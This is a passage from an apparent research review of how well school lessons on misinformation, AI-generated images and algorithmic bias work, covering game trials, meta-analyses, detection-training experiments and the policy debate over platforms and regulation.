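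But spotting a manipulation technique does not show whether a claim is true. A pupil who has learned only to distrust emotional language could reject a charity's accurate but very emotional appeal for flood victims, and believe invented figures presented in a calm, well-designed table.

### Bad News in Swedish classrooms

Many of the early results came from people who had chosen to play. Koffmar (2020), in *Online game has transnational impact as “vaccine” against fake news*, describes a test that players took inside the game. They had found the game through channels such as social media campaigns, and a high proportion were young, male and well educated. Koffmar adds that randomised trials of the English version with broader groups had found the same benefit. Neither kind of study shows what happens when a teacher makes a whole class play.

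Axelsson, Nygren and colleagues (2025), in *Bad News in the civics classroom*, tested the game with 516 upper secondary pupils at four Swedish schools. The pupils played alone, in pairs or as a whole class with a shared scorecard. They rated social media posts before and after playing, and became better at recognising manipulation techniques. According to Uppsala University's *Computer game made students better at detecting fake news* (2024), all three ways of playing worked, although the researchers had expected pairs to learn most because they could talk to each other. Pupils enjoyed the whole-class version most.

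The improvement was about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 up about 12 places if the others' scores stayed the same. The gain was measured against pupils' own earlier scores rather than against pupils who had not played, so some of it may have come from taking a similar test twice.

Pupils also reported feeling more positive about credible news sources, a good sign that they had not become distrustful of news in general. But these are self-reports from shortly after a lesson on misinformation, so they are weak evidence of how pupils would treat an accurate news story a month later.

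### Whether players become better judges or more suspicious

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford compares judging news to operating a radar. One skill is telling planes from static, and another is deciding how readily to call a blip a plane. A game might make players doubt true and false posts alike, as lesson B did in the worked example of discernment.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that this happened in the research on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They reanalysed five earlier studies using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. For each point on the rating scale, they calculated the shares of true and false items that would pass if that point were the cut-off for "true". The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a person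 rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A person who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Lowering every rating by one point does not change the area.

When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, and players just rated all news as less true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this a serious problem because rejecting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. For example, they think it is worse to doubt accurate evidence about vaccines, and perhaps go unvaccinated, than to believe that phone masts spread COVID-19.

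They had not preregistered their analysis by publishing a plan in advance, but an independent experiment soon reached the same conclusion. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report that four teams of Canadian psychology students each repeated an earlier study of the game. The original study used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, so it provided little evidence about true news. The students used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Of their 353 participants, 180 played Bad News and the rest played Tetris.

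Players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, which matches the original finding, but their belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51, while the Tetris group changed much less. The area under the curve did not improve, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this measure than if it had an effect. In one of the four teams, the game reduced belief in false tweets more than in true ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

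Other short interventions have a similar side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, along with redesigned versions meant to do less damage. All of them reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible. *Effects of a News Literacy Video on News Literacy Perceptions* reports that people who had watched a news-literacy video found the next video less credible, whether or not it was accurate. These results give some support to the researcher danah boyd's argument that media-literacy teaching can feed cynicism, although none of these experiments tested a school course.

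Roozenbeek, van der Linden and their colleagues have responded partly by improving the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that games may affect how people judge real news. They added exercises in which players judge items and are told whether they judged correctly, and players became better at telling true from false. This makes sense, because Bad News gives players plenty of practice with falsehoods but very little with accurate reports.

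However, feedback doesn't always help. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) randomly assigned 282 people to four groups. Two groups practised judging true and false headlines with feedback, one with game elements and one without. A third played Bad News, and the fourth did nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged new headlines, though with about 70 people in each, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

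Defenders of the games also have their own results on discernment. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) found that players became better at telling true from false, even when the false story carried the name of a news outlet on their own political side. The newest evidence in their favour is a meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025), who applied signal detection theory to inoculation experiments and concluded that inoculation improves discernment without making people more sceptical in general. Van der Linden is also an author of this study. Because it covers other kinds of inoculation as well as games, its average may not hold for Bad News.

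*Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, notes that the dispute is still open. How effective a game appears depends heavily on the test items. If the true items are dull official announcements and the false ones are lurid conspiracy theories, players can tell them apart by tone, and the game will look effective. Tone doesn't help players when the true items are also surprising or emotional.

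While researchers still disagree, a teacher can follow the game with a mix of true and false posts and discuss the true ones that pupils rejected. Lessons don't inevitably make pupils distrustful in general. In Bihar, they reduced belief in false claims about six times as much as belief in true ones.

### What the meta-analyses found

Games are only one way to teach media literacy, and single trials can mislead, so researchers have pooled studies of many methods. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants in total and found an average effect size of 0.60, the highest recent estimate.

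*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) covers a narrower skill, judging whether a source is credible, and excludes studies that dealt only with checking claims. It pools 64 studies with 17,120 participants, and 39 of the studies took place in schools. The average effect was 0.42, or 0.36 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

The table converts these effect sizes into plainer terms. The third column shows the share of people without the teaching who would score below the average person who received it. If the teaching had no effect, this would be 50 per cent. The last column assumes a 20-question test with a standard deviation of 3 points.

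| Pooled result | Effect size | Untaught people outperformed | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: all outcomes | 0.60 | 73% | 1.8 points |
| Huang and colleagues: discernment | 0.76 | 78% | 2.3 points |
| Huang and colleagues: disbelieving misinformation | 0.27 | 61% | 0.8 points |
| Fendt and colleagues: all outcomes | 0.42 | 66% | 1.3 points |
| Fendt and colleagues: all outcomes, corrected | 0.36 | 64% | 1.1 points |
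| Fendt and colleagues: judging credibility | 0.29 | 61% | 0.9 points |

If untaught pupils averaged 12 out of 20, taught pupils would average 13.8 on the most generous overall estimate and about 13 on the corrected one. That gain is worth a few hours of teaching, but most pupils would still make many mistakes.

Huang, Jia and Yu also report an effect of 1.04 on sharing misinformation, which would mean that the average taught person did better than 85 per cent of untaught people. This is hard to believe, given that the effect on sharing in Bihar was 0.21. Researchers usually ask people what they would share rather than watching what they do share, and anyone who has just had a lesson on misinformation knows which answer is expected.

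Huang, Jia and Yu found in their analysis that courses with several sessions had larger effects than single sessions. Teaching also worked better in cultures with high "uncertainty avoidance", where people tend to dislike ambiguity and prefer clear rules. College students gained more than adults recruited through paid online work, perhaps because the students were more attentive. None of these comparisons is randomised, so longer courses may have done better for other reasons, such as a keener teacher or an easier test.

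In *Media Literacy Interventions*, Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012) had already found that programmes with several sessions worked better. Their meta-analysis of 51 programmes found an average effect of 0.37, although the programmes covered media literacy in general rather than misinformation. Fendt and colleagues found only a weak link between the length of a course and its effect. For lateral reading, each extra 100 minutes of teaching was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in the effect, but for some other methods longer courses had smaller effects.

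Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four methods that Fendt and colleagues compared, at 0.55. The average effect was 0.42 for teaching pupils to read like historians, 0.41 for teaching them to examine who wrote a document, when and why, and 0.35 for comparing several documents. Lateral reading's lead is uncertain because it is significant only by the lenient standard that Fendt and colleagues chose.

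### Evidence on school-age children

The average effect for studies in schools was also 0.42, and Fendt and colleagues found similar effects for participants with primary education (0.41) and secondary education (0.46). This suggests that teenagers are old enough to benefit. But the youngest group studied had an average age of almost ten, and Fendt and colleagues know of no controlled study of lateral reading with younger children. There is therefore very little direct evidence for England's plan to teach five-year-olds about misleading content.

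A newer meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Education and Misinformation in Social Media Among Adolescents* (Rodríguez Castillo, Mendoza Carrera and colleagues, 2026), covers only adolescents. It reviewed 46 studies from 2019 to 2025 and pooled 18 of them. It found that lessons significantly improved teenagers' ability to identify misinformation and made them less willing to share it.

The journal published the reviewers' comments on the first version, and they are a reason for caution. One reviewer asked for the exact search terms, which anyone repeating the review would need, and for more detail on each study's follow-up period and risk of bias. The other pointed out that the paper didn't discuss its limitations. The authors revised the paper, and the first reviewer then recommended publication. The analysis supports the view that lessons can help teenagers, but its measures of success don't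 show whether the teenagers also came to doubt accurate news.

Most of this research comes from rich countries. Of the 64 studies that Fendt and colleagues pooled, 24 were American, 10 German and 9 Israeli. But Blair and colleagues report that UNESCO's 26 media-literacy programmes in 2022 and 2023 covered 59 countries and regions, 54 of them in the Global South. The shortage of research from poorer countries makes the Bihar trial more valuable.

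### Why the averages are probably too high

Part of the problem is what researchers measure. In the analysis by Fendt and colleagues, teaching had an effect of 0.52 on what people knew about sources but only 0.29 on how well they judged credibility. An average that includes both overstates how much lessons improve credibility judgments, which matter most. Self-ratings can inflate an average further because they record confidence rather than skill.

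Small studies add to the problem when journals prefer positive results. Suppose that a lesson has a true effect of 0.2. With 25 pupils in each group, the observed effect must be about 0.57 to be statistically significant, which overestimates the benefit almost threefold. With 500 pupils in each group, 0.12 is enough. If the small studies that found no significant effect go unpublished, a meta-analysis will include only the small studies that overestimated the benefit.

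Fendt and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that this kind of publication bias was unlikely, but one of their results suggests otherwise. About 51 per cent of the effects they examined were statistically significant, but they estimated that only 16 per cent would have been significant if researchers had reported every test. The top of the range for that estimate was 32 per cent. They asked researchers for unpublished work, but 59 of their 64 studies were journal articles.

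Some lessons may also fail even when the average effect is positive. Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.33 and 1.17. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in eight would be below zero, meaning that the lesson did harm. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, also warn that media-literacy interventions do not always have the desired effect. A ministry therefore cannot assume that its course will have the average effect.

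An effect of about 0.3 seems more realistic for a well-taught course than 0.6. The Bihar trial had almost as many participants as all the studies in the analysis by Fendt and colleagues combined. It found an effect of 0.32 for health claims, close to the 0.29 in their analysis for judging credibility.

### How quickly the effects fade

Most researchers test people soon after a lesson. Fendt and colleagues identify only three of their studies as including a later test, so their average provides almost no evidence of what pupils can do the following term.

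The best evidence on how these effects fade comes from adults. Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people in five experiments on inoculation. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, but the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders of the lesson helped preserve the benefit, so forgetting is probably an important reason the effects fade.

In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Thomas Nygren and Evgenia Efimova tested pupils at one Swedish school in December 2023 and again in April 2024, about three months after most of the teaching. They had both sets of results for 459 pupils. Of these, 198 had played Bad News and 182 had used the News Evaluator, a 20-minute exercise in checking news items. Both groups then had a discussion with their teacher. The remaining 79 did neither activity.

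The players had not improved at telling true tweets from false ones. The pupils rated three false tweets and one true one on a seven-point scale. The gap between the true tweet's rating and the average rating of the false ones grew by 0.03 points among players and by 0.13 among pupils who had done neither exercise, a difference that chance could easily explain. Players trusted the true tweet no less than before, so there was no sign of lasting distrust, though a single true tweet is a poor test of it.

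The News Evaluator did no better at changing habits. Before the exercise, 12 per cent of its users said they had used a tool such as Google or reverse image search during the test. Three months later, 13 per cent said so.

Many pupils also had special lessons in up to three of five subjects. In social science they compared free-speech laws in Sweden, Hungary and the United States, and in art they manipulated images themselves. These lessons had no detectable lasting effect. That is discouraging for countries such as Finland that spread media literacy across subjects, but only 18 pupils in the analysis had the science lesson and 21 the art lesson, far too few to judge either.

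Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) announced that short lessons have "no long-term effect". That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Nygren and Efimova had planned for 1,000 pupils, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33, but had fewer than half that number, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. They also couldn't fully control how the school assigned classes to the exercises. Because they didn't test pupils straight after the lessons, they can't show whether a benefit faded or never existed at this school.

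Nygren wants pupils to practise judging sources regularly and in different subjects. The study tested only isolated lessons, so it can't confirm that this works, but results from longer courses are somewhat encouraging. Canadian pupils who took the CTRL-F course kept their gains for six weeks, and most of the gain in Bihar lasted about four months. A school that uses Bad News would do better to make it the first of several lessons, and to return to the same techniques with new examples, including true ones, before pupils forget them.

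## Lessons on AI-generated images and on algorithmic bias

The lessons in the last three sections mostly teach pupils to judge claims and websites. The new curricula also cover recognising AI-generated content and understanding algorithmic bias, but researchers know much less about how to teach these. Most of the evidence on spotting AI-generated images comes from adults. Research on algorithmic bias has mostly measured what pupils know about it, and there is little evidence on how they behave.

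### How well young people spot AI-generated content

In one study, young children did no better than chance at identifying AI-generated texts and pictures. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, gave 37 American children aged 6 to 10 a set of 128 short texts and pictures and asked whether a teacher or an AI system had made each one. The children had watched the AI system write a story and make a picture, and they knew that it had made exactly half the items. They were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for 49 adults who did the same task.

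The children did worst on faces, at 43 per cent, because they tended to take AI-generated faces for real ones. Adults make this mistake too. *When fakes feel real* reports that participants, especially older ones, judged deepfake faces to be more real than photographs of actual people.

The test was limited because most of the children came from well-off families and the pictures came from older generators, which left more mistakes to notice. Older children in the group did no better than younger ones. One child reasoned that only a photo could capture all the detail of some burnt corn, which was a reasonable assumption a few years ago. England plans to teach children of this age to recognise misleading content, and these results suggest that AI-generated pictures would be poor material for those lessons.

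The evidence on teenagers is thinner. *Teenagers' Ability to Detect Synthetic Media* (Nagori, 2026), a high school student's research project, reports that 32 participants were right about 66 per cent of videos, some real and some made with OpenAI's Sora. The sample is too small to say much about teenagers in general. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 18, and about 35 per cent said that fake content had deceived them, according to *American teens are increasingly misled by fake content online, report shows* (Reilly). The true share is probably higher, because teenagers can only report the fakes they later found out about. In the same survey, 41 per cent had come across content that was real but misleading, which being able to spot AI would not help them recognise.

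Results for adults vary widely:

- Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is no longer Believing*, a student project, found that people were right about 52 per cent of videos when the fakes came from 2025 generators.
- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54 per cent accuracy among 165 people who judged deliberately difficult pictures.
- *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) found much higher accuracy, 76 per cent for AI-generated images and 74 per cent for real photographs.

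Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of fakes. In the last of these studies, accuracy on individual AI-generated images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. Someone who wants to deceive people can generate fifty pictures and post the most convincing one, so the results for difficult pictures are a better guide to deliberate deception. People may not realise how hard it is to spot fakes. The Nation (2026) reports a Yale poll in which most Americans were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos.

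*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that adults detected both AI-generated faces and voices better than chance, but that being good at one did not mean being good at the other. A lesson on images may therefore do little to help a pupil recognise a phone call that imitates her mother's voice.

### Why lists of visible flaws go out of date

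Many lessons teach pupils to look for flaws such as extra fingers, shadows that fall the wrong way, or lips that don't match the words. These are weaknesses of particular generators, and developers work to remove them. Mismatched lips, for example, became a less useful clue once Google's video generator could produce pictures with synchronised sound.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, looked for 18 kinds of flaw in 100 face images from each of five generators. They found 13 kinds in images from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, but only 5 in images from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Earrings were mismatched in more than half of the StyleGAN2 faces that wore them, but always matched in the GPT-5 images. Comparing earrings would therefore have helped a pupil recognise the older images but not the newer ones.

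However, some newer images were easier to spot. Before any training, adults were right about 57 per cent of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 and at least 75 per cent when they came from GPT-5. Guo and colleagues put this down to the overly perfect look of many GPT-5 faces, which people notice without knowing where to look. But developers can fix this flaw too, and users may be able to avoid it by asking for an ordinary phone snapshot. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies, found that detection generally gets harder as fewer visible faults remain.

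An outdated tip for spotting fake images can do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 in 100 fake photographs of people show a malformed hand when a teacher writes her lesson, but only 2 in 100 do two years later. A pupil who checks the hands and trusts any picture that passes would have accepted 60 in 100 fakes at first, and would now accept 98. Because she has checked, she may also be more confident than a classmate who never had the lesson. A malformed hand is still good evidence that a picture is fake, but she can learn almost nothing from a normal one.

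### Experiments that trained people to spot fakes

Training can work, at least when it matches the fakes people will see. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 524 adults to one of the five generators and to one of two kinds of training. The general training covered flaws from all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The specific training covered only the generator whose images the person would judge, in a shorter video and five questions. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether a single image was real or AI-generated. Half of the images were real.

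| Generator | General training: before and after | Specific training: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57%, 68% | 58%, 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65%, 72% | 65%, 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73%, 77% | 70%, 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88%, 81% | 89%, 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75%, 76% | 82%, 94% |

General training hardly changed overall accuracy on the GPT-5 test, because people caught more of the fakes but also rejected more real photographs. Specific training avoided this problem, but it depends on knowing which generator to study, and a pupil who sees a suspicious photograph in her feed doesn't know what made it.

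When 342 people retook the test five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Most studies of media literacy follow people for much less time. The repeat test used the same images, but people also did about as well on a set of new ones. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the original improvement may have come from practice at the task.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons with no training in a study of 1,200 American adults. Untrained people recognised 61 per cent of the fake images. Written tips about common flaws raised this to 69 per cent, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74 per cent. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference. The result for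 the explanation suggests that knowing roughly how a generator works doesn't help people to recognise its pictures.

After two weeks, none of the trained groups was significantly better than the untrained one. The effect on real images is also uncertain. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80 per cent of the real images, compared with 84 per cent in the untrained group. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the tips did not make people more sceptical, but their test was inconclusive and could not rule out a fall of about nine percentage points.

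Even a four-point fall would matter in a feed where most pictures are real. If 5 in 100 pictures were fake, a pupil who used the tips would catch less than one more fake in every 100 pictures, but would wrongly reject about four more real ones.

Training doesn't always make people mistake more real images for fakes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute session. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they recognised more of the real images. They started at 73 per cent, about the same as the general public, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026). But because analysts study evidence for a living, they may learn more from half an hour of training than 13-year-olds would.

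The youngest people in any of these training experiments were undergraduates. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024), 79 students learned to listen for signs of fake audio and 25 did not. The untrained students improved more between the two tests. The trained students said "unsure" less often, but they may have become more reluctant to accept that a clip was real.

Langer and colleagues leave the question of whether training would help children to later research. A useful school trial would include plenty of real photographs and test pupils again the following term. It would also include some fakes from a generator released after the lesson, since pupils will go on to encounter fakes from newer generators.

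### Tracing the source, other coverage and provenance labels

Pupils can often learn more by investigating where a picture came from than by studying its pixels. A reverse image search works well for reused old photographs but much less well for newly generated pictures. Finding no earlier copy is weak evidence about whether a picture is real or generated.

Checking for other coverage is a form of lateral reading, and it works best for public events. If a video shows an explosion at a busy railway station, dozens of people should have filmed it, and news outlets should soon report it. However, a lack of reports in the first ten minutes means little. The method also fails for private events, because no newspaper will report whether a video of a 14-year-old at a party is genuine.

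Deepfakes of private individuals are a problem in schools. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 pupils in Years 7 to 10. About 7 per cent said they had been the subject of a deepfake, and the same share said they had made one. Only 34 per cent were confident they would know what to do if someone made a deepfake of them. Pupils need to know how to report a deepfake and who will help them, which a lesson on detection may leave out.

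A provenance label is a signed record of how a file was made. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, which a group of technology and media companies developed. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a record to the file, such as the date and the name of the tool.
2. The software calculates a short code from the image. Any change to the image would produce a different code.
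3. It signs the code and the record with a secret digital key.
4. Someone else's software uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has altered the image without adding a new signed entry, the check fails.

A valid label can show pupils that an AI tool made a picture, however realistic it looks. But a screenshot creates a new file without the original's record of how it was made, and Guo and colleagues note that labels may disappear when people crop or repost images. People can also use generators that attach no label. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether a picture is a genuine photograph or a fake.

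A valid label also doesn't show that a claim is true. A signed date could expose an old flood photograph presented as new, but it wouldn't reveal that the people in it were acting. A teacher could demonstrate the limits of labels by giving pupils a labelled picture and a screenshot of it, and asking them to check both. Automatic detectors can't easily replace labels, since Geissler and colleagues describe them as often inaccurate and quickly obsolete.

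### Training a classifier on lopsided data

In the standard lesson on algorithmic bias, pupils produce the bias themselves using a free tool such as Google's Teachable Machine, which learns from examples to sort pictures into categories. *Use Scenarios & Practical Examples of AI Use in Education* (2023) outlines such lessons for ages 8 to 18.

Suppose a class trains a model to tell mugs from drinking glasses, using pictures in which most of the mugs are white. The pupils then test the model on 20 new white mugs and 20 new blue ones. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

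| Mugs in the training pictures | White mugs recognised | Blue mugs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 36 white, 4 blue | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 72 white, 8 blue | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 36 white, 36 blue | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The first model misses 5 per cent of white mugs and 45 per cent of blue ones. Doubling the number of pictures barely helps, because the new pictures are as unbalanced as the old ones. Adding pictures of blue mugs closes the gap. The drop from 19 to 18 white mugs recognised could easily be chance, which is a useful point for the class to discuss.

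The choice of test pictures matters as much as the choice of training pictures. If the pupils had tested the first model on mugs of which 90 per cent were white, it would have recognised about 91 per cent of them, and they might have declared it a success. *Collaborative Machine Learning Model Building with Families Using Co-ML* (2023) describes a similar problem with existing classroom tools. Beginners tend to train and test a model on their own pictures, so they don't find out that it fails for other people. Swapping models with classmates helps to reveal these failures.

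The lesson can leave pupils thinking that more varied data will cure any bias. Suppose a school trains a system to predict who needs extra help, using teachers' past decisions as labels. If those teachers overlooked quiet pupils, the system will learn to overlook them too, even if the data include thousands of them. Because the labels are at fault, the class would have to ask who made the original decisions and how. In *Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity*, Eynon suggests that pupils use coding to explore bias and discrimination in AI, which could include cases like this one.

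### Gender Shades as a historical example

Teachers often use *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, to connect the classroom model to real systems. The study tested three commercial systems that guessed from a photograph whether someone was male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and counted errors separately by sex and skin colour.

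IBM's system was about 88 per cent accurate overall, but it misclassified 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. A teacher can show the class the overall figure, ask whether they would buy the system, and then reveal the error rate for each group. Pupils who have just counted white and blue mugs should recognise the method.

The figures describe systems from 2018, so a teacher who presents them as current would misinform the class. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the companies' systems again, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2 per cent, and IBM's had roughly halved. The study is therefore a good example of how public testing can lead companies to improve a product. The systems guessed people's sex and did not identify individuals, so the study doesn't measure how often police face recognition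 picks out the wrong person.

### What evaluations of school courses measured

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to develop one of the most thoroughly evaluated courses, Developing AI Literacy (DAILy). The 30-hour course combines technical ideas with ethics and careers. *Developing Middle School Students' AI Literacy* (Lee, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reported that pupils knew more about potential bias in AI after taking an early version of the course as an online summer workshop.

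*An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms*, by Zhang, Lee and Moore, then tested whether the course worked when ordinary teachers taught it. Two technology teachers taught it to 89 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in 2022–23. The comparison group was 69 pupils whom the same teachers had taught the year before, without the course. Both groups started at a similar level on a multiple-choice test of AI concepts. The pupils who took the course finished with 64 per cent and the comparison group with 56 per cent, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

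This is a good result, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the taught group's school year, so those pupils may have learned more about AI outside lessons. The test covered subjects such as neural networks and supervised learning, with no separate score reported for bias. The teachers had received about 50 hours of training, far more than most governments offer. No later test measured how much pupils remembered.

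Learning about bias may have made AI less appealing to pupils. Their interest in AI fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. One teacher said many of her pupils disliked the lesson on bias and felt offended by what they found. Teachers suggested adding more examples of how AI helps people. That seems reasonable as long as the examples don't displace the lesson on bias, since some disappointment is a sensible response to learning that a product works badly for people like you.

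Other evaluations rely on what pupils say about themselves. Bergh and colleagues studied one-day workshops by Day of AI Australia, surveying 205 pupils beforehand and 163 afterwards. Pupils rated their understanding of AI bias more highly after the workshop. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers could not match each pupil's answers from before and after because the surveys were anonymous. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) also relied on ratings, which were high for critical engagement with AI.

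### Whether pupils treat AI differently afterwards

Some AI-literacy lessons change how pupils use a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how chatbots work and why they make mistakes, then practised improving questions and judging answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 from other classes solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

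For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to put to the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information. When pupils used one of the incomplete questions, those who had attended the workshop followed it up 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

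Whether a class had the workshop depended on its timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. Even so, the study recorded what pupils did, which their answers to questionnaires about AI did not predict. This is a good reason to distrust evaluations that use only questionnaires.

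A much shorter lesson had a worse result, as it did not reduce students' over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong suggestions. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, or only the text's general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

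| | Accepted correct suggestions | Accepted wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% | 25 points |

Students who read the full text rejected more of the correct suggestions, but did not accept significantly fewer of the wrong ones. They had become more suspicious but no better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as in lesson B in the worked example of discernment. With only 36 students, the result needs repeating, but it fits the experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, in which urging people to distrust an AI system's advice tended to make their performance worse.

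Neither the French workshop nor the Estonian text was mainly about algorithmic bias. Some students in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* did consider bias, judging AI answers by how they represented or affected different groups, but the study did not test whether a lesson had led them to do so. None of these studies shows that understanding bias changes what a pupil does with a chatbot's answer.

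The effect may well be small, because a pupil who reads a single answer has no error rates to compare. A class could instead run a small test, such as asking a chatbot for 20 school references for "Emma" and 20 for "Jack", with every other detail the same, and counting how often each set praises intelligence or kindness. An evaluation could then check whether pupils think to run such a test when they meet a new system.

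The evidence on recommended videos covers only whether pupils recognise that an app uses AI. After the Australian workshops, the share who knew that Netflix uses AI rose from 39 to 66 per cent, and for TikTok from 83 to 96 per cent. Their answers about calculators and microwaves hardly changed, so they weren't just ticking more boxes. But Bergh and colleagues did not record what pupils watched, and neither did any of the other evaluations here. A pupil may know why an app chose a video and still watch it. Researchers could test whether lessons change pupils' behaviour by giving taught and untaught pupils the same simulated feed and recording which videos they skip, search for or check.

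## The policy debate: what schools can do, and who should decide what they teach

Supporters of compulsory lessons on misinformation and AI can make their case even if the lessons have only a modest effect. An effect of about 0.3 standard deviations is worth having if every child gets it, and school reaches nearly every child. *Media literacy belongs at the heart of this bold new curriculum*, an article on LabourList, a news site for supporters of Britain's Labour Party, adds that younger teenagers still trust their teachers. Adults often don't see the short videos that pupils watch, so a regular lesson may be one of the few times an adult hears about them.

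Lessons also restrict speech less than removing posts does. Suppose a platform carries a million posts, of which 20,000 are false, and its software removes 90 per cent of the false posts and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the true ones. It would delete 18,000 false posts and 19,600 true ones, and nobody could read those true posts on the platform. A pupil may also wrongly reject a true post, but the post is still there and she can change her mind.

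Schools can also repeat the teaching. Six hours a year from age 5 to 16 would come to 66 hours, eleven times the length of the full course in Bihar. No trial has tested a course that long, so nobody knows how much the later years would add.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, wants media literacy to be compulsory but warns that no education system has ever reached everyone. She adds that education tends to widen the gap between richer and poorer groups unless governments target it carefully.

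### Whether lessons let platforms off the hook

Livingstone is also among the best-known critics of relying on lessons. She says that merely suggesting media literacy seems to be enough to deflect attention from politically harder measures, and that such suggestions rarely lead to money or concrete policies. In another post, from 2018, she explains that education appeals partly because it is far less controversial than trying to regulate the internet.

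David Buckingham, who has studied media education for decades, puts more weight on how platforms make money. In *Ten arguments against a social media ban* (2026), he argues that because platforms sell targeted advertising, they profit from holding people's attention and design their services to do it. If schools teach children to cope with these services, the companies have no reason to change a profitable design.

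British history gives this objection some support. Buckingham (2025), in *Media bans and 'media literacy'*, recalls that the term "media literacy" entered British policy in the early 2000s, when the government was deregulating the media and wanted individuals to be able to handle the consequences. Wallis and Buckingham describe media literacy as a solution that policymakers attached to one problem after another, beginning with violence on screen. A 2003 law required Ofcom, the media regulator, to promote media literacy. According to Livingstone, a new government withdrew financial and political support for this work in 2010, which left people with lighter regulation and little help in coping with it.

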